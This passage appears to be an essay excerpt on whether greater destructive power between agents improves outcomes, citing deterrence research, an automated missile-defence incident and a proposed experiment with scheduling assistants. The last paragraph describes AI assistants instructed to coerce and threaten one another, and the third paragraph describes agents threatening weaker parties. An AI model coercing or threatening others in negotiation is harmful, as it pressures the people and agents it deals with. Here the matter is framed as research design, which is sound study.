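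Whether greater destructive power leaves agents better off depends on how often deterrence fails. Suppose A and B can each destroy 10 units of the other's wealth, and fear of retaliation prevents this 90% of the time. Each then loses 1 unit on average. If their destructive power grows to 100 units, they will be better off only if the chance of failure falls below 1%. More destructive power gives both agents a reason to be careful, but it doesn't prevent accidents or mistaken commitments.

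Dafoe and colleagues point out that the world has not seen more destruction since nuclear weapons arrived, because leaders who have them have been less aggressive toward each other. But they also call the Cuban Missile Crisis a near catastrophe, and a single history can't show how likely deterrence was to fail. Automation may add to the danger. Hammond and colleagues describe an automated American missile defence system that shot down a British plane in 2003, killing both people on board. Its operators had a minute to override it but trusted the system.

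Deterrence also fails to protect anyone who can't retaliate. Two large firms whose agents could ruin each other might leave each other alone but still threaten a small supplier. An agent may be able to attack others online without being able to defend itself. Hammond and colleagues warn that if attacking skills improve faster than defences, coercion could become easier and more widespread.

Smith and colleagues' scheduling task could provide a more direct test. Their experiments instructed only one of the two assistants to coerce, so researchers could compare negotiations in which neither assistant can make threats, only one can, or both can, and then add a third assistant that can't. If the 2020 argument is right, two assistants that can both make threats should do about as well against each other as two that can't. The third assistant's results would show whether it does worse when the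 others can make threats.
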